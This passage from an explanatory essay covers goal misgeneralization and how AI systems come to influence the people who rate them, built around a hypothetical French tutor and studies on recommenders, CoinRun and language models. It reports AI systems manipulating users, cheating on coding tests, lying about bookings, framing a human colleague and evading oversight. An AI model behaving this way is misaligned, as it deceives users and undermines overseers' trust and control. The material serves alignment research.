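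The French tutor could run into a similar problem without ever trying to influence anyone. Suppose the simulated student in its training is nervous for all 10 turns, and encouragement gets good ratings because it helps the student attempt harder sentences. A real student who takes lessons for a year may become confident, partly thanks to the tutor. Everyone wanted this change, but the student may then need correction more than encouragement. A tutor like the 25-step agents would encourage this student less than it did at first, but still too much, because its training never included a confident student.

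### Felling the last tree

Developers might hope to avoid such failures by letting the system keep learning after release. Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld examines this possibility. The agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down on a 10×10 grid, which holds ten trees at the start. Whenever there are fewer than ten, a new one may grow, with probability

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n)/log 11)

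where n is the number of trees left. With nine trees standing, the probability is about 29%. With one, it is about 9%, and with none, it is one in a million. If the game makes this draw at every step, an agent that always leaves nine trees can chop about 29 in 100 steps, provided it reaches each new tree at once. An agent that chops everything gets the original ten, plus any that grow back while it is working, and then almost nothing.

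The agent learns in 256 copies of this grid, which never reset. There is no separate test, so Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent has experienced up to a given moment as its training.

At first, the agent moves at random and rarely chops a tree, so the grids are usually full. Chopping faster always increases its reward at this stage, because it is too unskilled to use up the trees. The same improvements therefore serve both "chop trees sustainably" and "chop trees as fast as possible". Then the agent becomes good enough to chop down the last tree in most of the grids, and its reward stays near zero for a long time.

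The researchers tracked the agent's "affinity" for trees, which compares the number of trees it chops with the numbers for a random agent and a greedy one:

affinity = (agent − random)/(greedy − random)

If the random agent chopped 20 trees in a trial, the greedy agent 100 and the learning agent 60, the learning agent's affinity would be (60 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.5. Trees grew back immediately in these trials, so the researchers could measure how the agent behaved with any number of trees. Before the collapse, it chopped well above the random rate even with only one to three trees on the grid. Its affinity at those numbers later fell to almost zero, and the forest recovered. Eventually the agent mostly left the trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped heavily when there were seven or more.

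The agent can recover because trees grow back. On a single bare grid, a new tree takes about a million steps to appear, but across 256 bare grids one would appear roughly every 3,900 steps. If the agent leaves that tree standing, the chance of another rises from one in a million to 9%. Copies of the grid where the agent happens to leave a few trees standing therefore soon offer more reward, so the learning method can reinforce that behavior. This is a plausible explanation of the recovery, though Shah and colleagues don't trace it in detail. When they set the minimum probability of regrowth to zero, the agent still cut down every tree and never recovered, because it could still learn but had no trees left to provide reward.

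It is debatable whether the collapse counts as goal misgeneralization or a capability failure. The agent took a long time to learn restraint, but it spent much of that time on grids with hardly any trees, so the delay doesn't show how much tuning it needed.

The example suggests that continued learning corrects a bad attitude only if the damage is reversible and lowers the reward. A tutor that keeps learning from real students might not receive lower rewards, because students whose standards have dropped may keep rating it highly.

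### Two tests of shortsightedness

Another way to discourage influence is to train a system to consider only its immediate reward, so that it has nothing to gain from making a user easier to please later. Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tasks, which they call unit tests, to check whether learning methods produce this shortsightedness. In both, the learner can do slightly worse now to make the next round easier. A learner that does this fails the test, even if its long-run score improves.

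In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so the best predictions for the current round are 0 and 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. Suppose each number normally has a variance of 1. Predicting 0 and 0 then gives an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises the error on that number to about 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, but eliminates the error on the first number in the next round. A learner that does this every round has an average error of about 1.25.

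The other test is the prisoner's dilemma against the agent's own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | ½ |
| Defected last round | −1 | −½ |

To pass the test, the agent has to defect. Defecting earns it half a point more than cooperating in the current round, whatever it did last round. But an agent that always defects gets −½ per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0.

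Simple learners almost always passed both tests, but learners often failed under population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%. Failures were most common in large populations with short intervals between replacements. A large population is more likely to include an unusual learner that gives up present reward for later reward, and selection can then spread it.

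Selection over a longer period only partly explains why agents cooperated, because they did so even when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the correlation that misled Q-learning also affected selection. A habitual cooperator tends to earn 0, because it usually cooperated last round too, while a habitual defector tends to earn −½.

In the paper's example, five agents always cooperate until one switches to defecting and earns ½. Selection then replaces one of the cooperators with a copy of the defector. In the next round, the copy also earns ½, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector earns −½. If both keep defecting, both earn −½ in the following round. The three remaining cooperators still earn 0, so selection starts replacing the defectors with copies of the cooperators. Defecting raises an agent's reward for only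 one round and then dies out, even though no part of the process uses more than one round's reward at a time.

Krueger and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. They isolated the effect of a longer period by replacing selection with a second learning process that maximized total reward over an interval. Agents then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round. They isolated the correlation by using Q-learning without selection, and 10 of 30 agents ended up mostly cooperating. This failure rate depends on an artificial start, in which the researchers set the agent's previous move to cooperation and gave it a made-up memory of defecting and losing half a point. Without such a start, Q-learning always led to defection.

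The remedy, called "context swapping", rotates learners between copies of the task. Under population-based training, a learner that cooperates then helps a rival survive. With swapping, no Q-learning agent settled on cooperation. Swapping also reduced cooperation under population-based training to nearly the level of simple learners, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time in populations of ten with selection after every round.

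These results show that developers can't assume a system has no incentive to influence users just because they gave it the objective of maximizing immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues argue in their paper on manipulation that incentives depend on the entire training setup, not just the objective. The results aren't direct evidence about a policy trained with a fixed evaluator, because they depend on an incentive that was present in training.

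The tests also can't easily reveal a finished chatbot's attitude. A follow-up post, *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, explains that the tests were meant for learning methods, not trained models. A learning method adapts to the rewards it receives, but someone would have to tell a finished language model the goal. And the model might cooperate only because it is imitating people in its training text who plan ahead.

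### A news recommender and its readers

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender learns to predict which article a reader will click, and its predictions determine which article it puts at the top. The simulation makes readers more interested in whatever type of article they see there. Types of reader who like the top article also use the site more, so they make up a growing share of the audience.

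The recommender can therefore become more accurate by making better predictions or by making its readers more predictable. Simple training rewards only the accuracy of each prediction. When the researchers added population-based training and kept the most accurate recommenders, accuracy improved faster. But readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and the interests ended up further from where they started. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

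At accuracies above 60%, recommenders trained with selection caused more of these changes than equally accurate ones trained without it, but below 60% they caused less change. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only relatively strong recommenders could take advantage of the incentive.

Swapping recommenders between copies of the site hardly affected the rate or extent of the changes when selection was in use. The copies started out identical, but each recommender changed the readers it served, so a recommender moved to another copy met readers with different tastes, for whom a different policy might be best. The same would happen if a company rotated its tutors among students who had already spent months with other tutors.

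The researchers call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality. They built the changes in readers' interests into the simulation, so it can't show how easily real people's tastes change. The extra change under selection also came from an incentive that was present in training, so it doesn't indicate how a policy trained with a fixed evaluator would behave.

### Scoring an action as if the user had stayed the same

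Under the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues, an action gets no credit for any reward that comes from changing the user. The indifferent tutor scored its speech in favour of rough French the same way.

Farquhar and colleagues work through the method in their example of the agent hurrying to an ice cream. The agent has three possible actions:

- Taking the long way earns 1 point and ends the episode.
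- Taking the short way earns 10 points and ends the episode, but only if the path is clear. If the person is still standing there, nothing happens.
- Barging pushes the person into the river and earns 0 points.

An ordinary reward-maximizer barges, takes the short way and gets 0 + 10 = 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. Under that assumption, the short way is worth nothing even after barging, so the agent takes the long way for 1 point.

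By the same calculation, barging and then taking the long way would also total 1 point, but one step later. The agent therefore leaves the person alone only if it at least slightly prefers to get its reward sooner.

The researchers then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident. When that happened, it took the short way. It earned 1.43 points on average. The researchers also scored the agents on a measure that subtracts 11 points for pushing the person, to represent what the designers really want. On this measure, the ordinary agent gets 10 − 11 = −1, while the path-specific agent gets 1 without random actions and averages 0.9 with them.

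Farquhar and colleagues consider it useful that the agent adapts after an accident, but the same behaviour could be harmful in a tutor. Suppose a careless remark by the tutor lowers the student's standards so far that good and poor teaching both fully satisfy them. A tutor that still used the student's original standards would score good teaching at 0.8 and poor teaching at 0.3. A tutor that started from the student's current standards, as the ice cream agent starts from the person's current position, would score both at 1.0. It wouldn't have lowered the student's standards on purpose, but it would no longer score good teaching higher than poor teaching.

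Keeping the original standards forever is a problem too, because people also change for good reasons. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest other ways to fill in the missing information. Developers could estimate how a student's standards normally develop, or simulate how they would develop under a trusted policy, such as an ordinary textbook course. But experiments alone can't measure path-specific effects that extend beyond a single step, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. They must also decide which changes in a person the system should get no credit for.

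### Less drift, but not none

A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives an example in which scoring that ignores changes in the reader prevents deliberate influence. A website suggests up to five posts in a row, and a reader who doesn't click a suggestion leaves. Readers click each cat post 50% of the time and a first panda post 40% of the time, but anyone who clicks the first panda post becomes so fond of pandas that they click every later one. Five cat posts get 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 ≈ 0.97 clicks on average, while five panda posts get 5 × 0.4 = 2. A system that ignores the reader's new fondness for pandas estimates only 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.0256 + 0.01024 ≈ 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it suggests the cat posts.

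Farquhar and colleagues tried their method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They kept population-based training but selected recommenders by how accurate each would have been if it hadn't changed readers' interests. They ran three versions, each filling in the unchanged interests differently. In all three, interests drifted less than under ordinary selection, with little or no loss of accuracy. The audience still changed as much as before, but the researchers had deliberately left out reader loyalty because they saw nothing wrong with winning readers through good service. Context swapping reduced the drift in interests at first but increased it later, as the recommenders became more accurate.

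Some drift remained under every method, as it did with random recommendations. An accurate recommender causes faster drift than a random one because it shows readers the same topics more often, so it can have more influence simply by being more accurate.

The random recommender is more relevant than the results of selection to a policy trained with a fixed evaluator, because the recommender influences users purely as a side effect, without any reward for doing so.

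Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "stable" if side effects are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but not under random fumbling. They suggest that a person's political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. If so, removing the incentive to influence those beliefs would provide a good deal of safety. But if the articles a reader finds most interesting also happen to be radicalizing, a recommender could radicalize the reader just by choosing interesting articles.

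Armstrong and Gorman illustrate a further difficulty with a mobile game. A new player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive sword may buy one, even though a cheaper sword is just as good. The designers can tell the matchmaking system to predict purchases from the player's original opinion of the swords, so that it gains nothing by changing that opinion. This works if the opinion is independent of everything else the match might change. If it isn't, Armstrong warns in the comments, the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the opinion. A researcher behind the incentive analysis agreed that removing an incentive to control something doesn't protect it from influence.

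The French tutor shows how this could happen. Suppose its speech in favour of rough French also helps an anxious student relax and learn faster, so that each later turn is worth 0.9 even by the old standard. Giving the speech then scores 0.6 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.7, compared with 8.0 for ordinary teaching, so the indifferent tutor gives it. The averse tutor subtracts its penalty of 0.2, gets 8.5 and gives the speech too. Either tutor could learn this in training with a fixed evaluator if the simulated student relaxed but kept the same standards. A real student's standards would drop as well. Neither tutor would gain anything from the drop, but someone who saw only the speech couldn't distinguish them from a tutor that gave it to get higher ratings.

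## How many counterexamples it took to change the learned goal

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin after training on levels that always had the coin at the end. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents, varying the share of levels with a randomly placed coin. When just 2% of training levels had one, the agent was far less likely to ignore the coin, and larger shares made this even less likely.

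Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied how far from the end the coin could lie. Their standard agent earned almost the same reward in test levels when the coin was invisible, so it was probably hitting coins by accident. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to go for coins anywhere, including the left and middle, where it had never seen one in training. The researchers chose coin positions in steps of 10% of the level's length. If the positions at 80%, 90% and 100% were equally likely, about two thirds of the training coins lay short of the end, which is more counter-evidence than the 20% figure may suggest.

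Changing the learned goal took much more variation in the corner maze. As Langosco and colleagues widened the region where the cheese could appear, the mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

This may be because the extra mazes were weaker evidence against the learned goal. An agent that always runs to the end of the level will miss some coins, even ones near the end. But a mouse that goes to the top right and then looks around will always find cheese placed there. With a 5×5 region, most mazes contradict "go to the corner square", but none contradicts "go to the top right, then find the cheese". So we can only count counterexamples relative to a particular proxy.

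### Defining the share of distinguishing levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* turns this count into a formal quantity. A level, θ, is one situation the agent may face, such as one maze layout. V(π; θ) is the return that policy π can expect in that level under the true goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper then defines two kinds of level:

- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal.
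- In a C-distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal.

The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β after release. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

A policy's regret in a level is the difference between the best possible return and the return the policy gets:

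G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

The maximum is over all policies π′. If a mouse could earn 0.9 by fetching the cheese but earns nothing because it goes to the corner, its regret in that maze is 0.9.

### Two theorems

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximize the average return over the training levels, and it usually ends slightly short of the maximum. The first theorem says that if it can end up to ε short, and α ≤ ε, then it may produce a policy that pursues the proxy after release. In symbols, there is a policy π that is best for the proxy after release and satisfies both of these conditions:

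V(π; training) ≥ max V(π′; training) − ε

V(π; release) < max V(π′; release) − βC

The proof constructs a policy that always does what is best for the proxy. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α.

Suppose a mouse that always finds the cheese earns 0.9 in every maze, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then averages 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, which is only 0.009 below the best. If 90% of mazes after release have the cheese elsewhere, the same mouse averages 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The theorem shows that training could produce this mouse, but not how likely that is.

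The second theorem concerns a different objective, called minimax expected regret. An adversary looks at the policy and chooses the mixture of levels, Λ, where the policy's regret is highest. Training tries to make this worst case as small as possible. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, then

V(π; release) ≥ max V(π′; release) − ε

whatever α and β are. To see why, suppose that the policy can tell which level it is in. Some policy then does the best thing in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the mixture it meets after release. The corner-seeking mouse fails this test, because the adversary can choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere and give it a regret of 0.9.

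The guarantee covers only levels the adversary is allowed to choose. If none of those levels is a maze with the cheese away from the corner, the corner-seeking mouse has no regret. The bound is also weaker when the policy can't tell which level it is in, as a tutor often can't tell how persuadable a student is.

It matters that the adversary looks for high regret rather than low scores. An adversary that looked for low scores mostly chose mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. For most values of α, these mazes made up about 80% of its choices, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes with the cheese in the corner. The mouse learned almost nothing from them. They produce no regret, because no policy could have done better.

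### How rare is too rare?

The researchers tested this in three maze games, with values of α from 0.001% to 10%, plus 0 and 100% for comparison. In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training produced a corner-seeking mouse until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in their version of Keys and Chests. In Cheese on a Dish, where the proxy is to go to the dish, about 1% was enough.

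These figures depend on how conspicuous the proxy is. The researchers had marked the dish's position on six of the yes-or-no grids that the mouse received, and the cheese's on only one. When they marked the dish on only one grid as well, ordinary training worked fairly well even at small values of α. Each extra grid made the mouse more likely to learn to go to the dish. We therefore can't use the 2% in CoinRun to predict how many counterexamples another system would need. CoinRun itself may have needed fewer, since Langosco and colleagues didn't test smaller shares.

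Longer training also helped a little. When 0.1% of the levels in Cheese on a Dish were distinguishing levels, the mouse gradually stopped going for the dish as training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower percentages, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training didn't match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million steps.

### Training more on the levels that go badly

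The regret-based methods approximate the adversary with a store of 4,096 levels. One, prioritized level replay, draws new levels from the training mixture, estimates the policy's regret on each, keeps those with the highest regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, and keeps the changed levels on which the policy's regret is high.

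As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, mazes with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so regret-based methods select them far more often than they occur in the mixture. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method prevented goal misgeneralization at an α of 1%, a tenth of what ordinary training needed, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers calculated by solving each maze, worked best. It was very robust in all three games at every nonzero share they tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

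Exact regret is rarely available outside such simple games. The more realistic version estimates it as the highest return the agent has ever earned in a level minus its current average there. In Keys and Chests, this estimate made ACCEL perform worse than ordinary training. Suppose a maze has 10 keys and 3 chests, and the mouse spends so long collecting keys that it has never opened more than one chest. Ignoring discounting, its real regret is 3 − 1 = 2, but the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0, so ACCEL drops the maze. In the original training mazes, with 3 keys and 10 chests, the mouse is much more likely to open several chests by luck and raise the estimate.

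An AI tutor could cause the same error. If it has never given a student an honest but unwelcome answer, nobody knows how well that answer would have scored, so its usual flattery may appear to have zero regret.

### Zero is different from rare

If 1 maze in 100,000 has the cheese away from the corner, a method that selects training mazes can find that maze and use it repeatedly. If no maze does, both selection and longer training fail because there is no counterexample to train on.

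In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never changed whether a maze was distinguishing, so ACCEL could make variations on a maze with misplaced cheese but couldn't create the first one. The researchers then allowed edits that moved the cheese to a random square. With these edits, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing mazes and could prevent goal misgeneralization even when α was 0.

To write such an edit, someone has to realize that the cheese could be somewhere else and have a program that can put it there, but they don't have to know that the mouse is likely to learn "go to the corner". Shah and colleagues consider it a core difficulty to anticipate the right kinds of variety, and point out that developers often fail to do so even for image classifiers.

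The new situations may also need to vary. In another test, the researchers kept the misplaced cheese within a small region near the corner. Ordinary training did badly on full-sized test mazes regardless of the region's size, while regret-based selection helped in some cases.

### Correcting a goal afterwards

Developers might discover which situations were missing from training only after a system has learned a goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* describes 96 agents that were trained to reach one coloured shape and then trained for another 3 million steps to reach a second one. The agents' preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even for features that the second object didn't have.

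If the objects in the two training stages shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left it with a much weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings would tend to develop a stronger preference for red without learning much about rings. Reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

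The persistence is less surprising given that the second-stage mazes contained only the new object. An agent that still preferred the old one lost no reward, so the second stage provided no counterexamples to the first goal. Similarly, teaching a tutor to be honest about grammar might not remove an earlier tendency to seek thanks unless seeking thanks lowered its score in the new lessons.

The study also presents a method for predicting such results, called latent policy gradients. It represents an agent's preferences with a few variables and simulates how training would change them. The predictions were accurate for these agents, even for types of training not used to fit the method. If something similar worked for chatbots, developers could estimate the effect of a training sequence before running it, but so far the evidence comes only from mazes.

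### Learning from new levels without rewards

Armstrong and colleagues built a corrected CoinRun agent without any rewarded counterexamples. The agent trained on ordinary levels and explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, where it received no reward. It saved the images from the first 50 steps of each of these new levels.

Their algorithm, ACE, compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It then produced two hypotheses about the reward, which corresponded to reaching the end of the level and getting the coin. The agent could then proceed in either of two ways:

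- A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two hypotheses. It collected the coin in 65.42% of test levels, halfway between the standard agent (59%) and the version with human help (72%).
- A human looked at one typical image for each hypothesis and picked the right one. The agent then trained on the new levels for 100,000 steps, using its own version of the chosen reward.

The second agent therefore needed only one binary choice from a human. But it also needed levels where the coin wasn't at the end, so the method still requires finding situations that distinguish the two goals, even though nobody has to score them. Because the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders can't easily check how much the result depends on details of CoinRun.

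For the French tutor, the equivalent would be to collect unrated conversations with students whose standards can change. The algorithm would have to generate "get high ratings" and "meet the student's original standards" as separate hypotheses, and a person would have to tell them apart. This is harder than choosing between two pictures, because a student who is happy with good French may look much like one who has stopped caring.

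The prudent approach could also fail. The speech in favour of rough French scores 9.6 in ratings and 7.8 by the student's old standard. Its average of 8.7 is higher than the 8.0 for ordinary teaching, so a prudent tutor would give the speech. Averaging works better in CoinRun because the coin is often on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can pursue both goals at once for most of it.

### Asking an expert

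An agent could also keep its learned goal and ask for help when something seems unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two CoinRun agents. The "weak" agent had trained with the coin always at the end of the level, and the "expert" had trained with it in random places. Whenever the weak agent asked for help, the expert chose its next move.

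In the first set of tests, the weak agent asked when it was unsure of its next move, for example when even its most likely move had a low probability. Asking raised its score, no matter how rarely it asked. But it usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of the level.

Trinh and colleagues next used a program that detects unusual images, applying it to either the screen or the weak agent's internal representation of the screen. Using the internal representation worked better, but it only roughly matched an agent that asked the expert for help at random moments. Asking at random also clearly beat asking when unsure, probably because more requests came early enough for the expert to lead the agent to the coin.

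To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two programs directly on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. Both did far better than every other method. The program that received the screen image called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The program that received only the weak agent's internal representation called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without. It tended to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins were.

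Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all. That conclusion may be too strong, since the second program might have found ledges easier to use than a faint trace of the coin. In a different CoinRun agent, researchers had found a feature that appeared to detect coins. But the result suggests that an agent may not detect a change in something its training gave it no reason to track.

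A tutor trained with a frozen evaluator might have the same blind spot. The evaluator's standards never changed, so training did little to teach the tutor to recognize when a student's standards are about to change. The tutor could be quite confident about a one-sided answer because the answer resembles many it gave in training, and it might ask for help only once the student was behaving strangely.

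Random checks would catch some of this, but they work better in CoinRun than in conversation. The expert had many chances to steer the agent during a level, whereas the tutor's speech about rough French takes a single turn. If a human reviewer replaced the tutor's reply in a random 10% of turns, nine out of ten of these speeches would still reach the student.

Asking for help also doesn't remove the need for counterexamples. In the experiment, the expert had learned from levels with the coin in random places, so it supplied the experience the weak agent lacked. A tutor would need a reviewer who can recognize unwanted influence and is available when it happens.

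### Giving the tutor persuadable students

If a tutor never has a chance to influence its evaluator during training, α is 0 for every pair of goals that differ only in how they treat such influence. Regret-based selection and longer training can't change this. The developers would first have to create lessons in which the tutor can influence its evaluator, much as ACCEL had to create levels with the cheese in a different place.

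They could do so with a simulated student whose standards drop when the tutor gives its speech, while a frozen copy of the student's original standards rates every turn. The tutor can then change the student but not the evaluator, so influencing the student no longer raises the tutor's score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that the reward in distinguishing levels is reliable, but acknowledges that real rewards may go wrong in such unusual cases. Here, the reward is reliable only if the frozen copy is a good judge of conversations with a changed student, and a rater whom the tutor has influenced would be a worse judge.

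Even with reliable scores, rare lessons of this kind might have little effect. By the old standard, the speech lowers a lesson's total from 8.0 to 7.8 out of 10, which is a regret of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin loses the whole reward, a regret of 1. If the coin were misplaced in 2% of levels and the agent missed it every time, it would lose an average of 0.02 per level. An approval-maximizing tutor would lose that much per lesson only if it met a persuadable student in every lesson.

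The loss is much larger if the tutor then teaches badly because the student no longer minds. Its total by the old standard falls to 3.3, a regret of 0.47, so the average loss would be the same 0.02 if about 4% of lessons had persuadable students. This comparison is rough, because a network's response to counterexamples depends on more than its average loss. But it suggests that changing the learned goal takes many more counterexamples when the influence is subtle than when it does obvious harm. Regret-based selection would also tend to choose lessons where the tutor makes larger mistakes over lessons with subtle influence.

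The developers would also have to decide how much of a student's outlook can change in these lessons. If the tutor learned not to change students' views on grammar, it might also leave their views on politics alone, as Shah and colleagues' agent learned to go for coins in parts of the level where it had never encountered a coin. Or it might learn something narrower, as the mouse did when the cheese stayed near the corner.

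## How language models differ from agents trained from scratch

The CoinRun agent began training with random weights, so everything it learned about coins, walls and monsters came from playing for reward. A chatbot's training starts from a language model that has already learned from text about lying, flattery and salesmanship, and about why people object to them.

This reading happens during pretraining, when the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, web pages and conversations. Nobody rates its replies at this stage. Afterwards, in post-training, developers use example conversations and rewards to turn the model into an assistant. So before the French tutor gives its first lesson, the model behind it may already be able to talk a student out of caring about grammar, and may also associate good teachers with not doing that.

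### Skill without practice

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a story that a Claude model completed after pretraining alone. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, and manipulating a real person takes the same kind of reasoning.

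Traces of such characters appear in the network very early in pretraining. A persona vector is a pattern of internal activity associated with a trait, such as being evil or funny, and adding it to a model's activity makes the model's replies show that trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for these vectors at successive points in the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model, and found that they formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for "evil", a trait that is simple and common online, soon reached full strength, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from the pretrained model also produced their traits in the finished assistant. Marks and colleagues describe earlier research showing that "evil" can be broken down into narrower concepts, including psychological manipulation.

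These results show that a model can represent a manipulator, which is different from behaving like one with users. Akbulut and colleagues measured how much Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour depended on its instructions. They had a program check the model's replies in conversations about public policy for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. When they told the model to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it only a hidden aim, such as winning support for a policy, and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8% did. Gemini had been through post-training, so the experiment can't show where it learned to use these cues.

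Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training. At first the model behaved almost entirely well, though it gave some bad advice and fairly often agreed with users' political views. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The training method could only reinforce replies that the model had already produced by chance, so the model must have been able to produce mild versions of the harmful replies from the start.

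The experiment also shows that a model's stated disapproval may be a poor guide to its behavior. After training, a chatbot that encouraged gullible users to take drugs still said, when asked in general, that recommending drug use was never excusable. Mixing safety examples into the training didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the data. However, the ratings used in training rewarded manipulation, so a fixed evaluator would put less pressure on any disapproval that a tutor brings from pretraining.

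### Disapproval from pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training text can give a model such norms. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the texts about AI. For some models, they added about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well in difficult situations. For others, they added the same amount about AI systems behaving badly. They also trained a model on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI.

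They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning that it went against what the developers or users would want. The scenarios covered deception, flattery and seeking power, among other things. The synthetic documents described situations like those in one set of questions, drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote no documents for a second set, drawn from textbooks. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any post-training:

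| Texts about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing between two options would choose the misaligned action half the time. The ordinary model did only slightly better, so pretraining on ordinary text may have given it little disapproval of misconduct, or it may have been too weak to apply what it had learned. The documents about good behaviour made a large difference, even on questions they didn't cover.

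Much of the difference survived post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra documents about good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But choosing between two answers is much easier than resisting temptation over a long conversation. The effect may also depend on later training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether material taught late in pretraining has lasting effects. It cites Korbak and colleagues, who found that the effects tended to disappear when a model was later trained to reason, and brought no clear improvement in more realistic tests.

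### From cheating on tests to harming people

Several researchers have trained a language model in one kind of misconduct and then tested whether it would commit another. In one of the first tests, Denison and colleagues (2024) used a carefully designed series of tasks to see whether models would progress from flattery to tampering with their own reward. Williams and colleagues describe the tampering as very rare.

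Later experiments found that misconduct could spread much further. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, and Marks and colleagues note that it even expressed a desire to take over the world. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found it after training on wrong answers in many other fields, after reinforcement learning, and in models that had never had safety training, so the loss of earlier safety training can't be the whole explanation.

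*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a similar experiment with rewards. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had to write programs that passed a set of tests. The researchers had changed the tests so that correct programs failed, and the model's instructions hinted at ways to pass without solving the problem. This training involved only scoring software. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated nearly 100% of the time by the end.

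The researchers then looked for misconduct towards people. In one scenario, the model works as a trading assistant and reads emails saying that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can frame someone by inventing a violation. The researchers averaged this test's results with those from a test of evading oversight and eight ratings from automated role-play. The five runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where a higher score means more misconduct. Misconduct rose along with cheating, and it did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat.

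Those runs, and others that Jose and Stastny trained on tests without loopholes, resemble the tutor more than the cheating runs do. A test without loopholes is a fixed evaluator that the model can neither change nor fool. Training with such an evaluator didn't make the model more likely to mistreat people when it later had the chance. But the training lasted only 24 steps, and framing a colleague is much more obviously wrong than giving a one-sided answer about grammar drills.

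The most important evidence about why learning to cheat led to wider misconduct came from a small change in the instructions. In some runs, the researchers told the model during training that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it later misbehaved about as little as if it had never cheated. This technique is called inoculation prompting. It may not always work, since an outside group, Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested.

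Misconduct can also spread from one way of influencing people to another. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot trained to nudge users towards harmful choices also lied to them about their travel bookings, without being trained to. But this transfer happened between only some of their settings. Their most harmful chatbots often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

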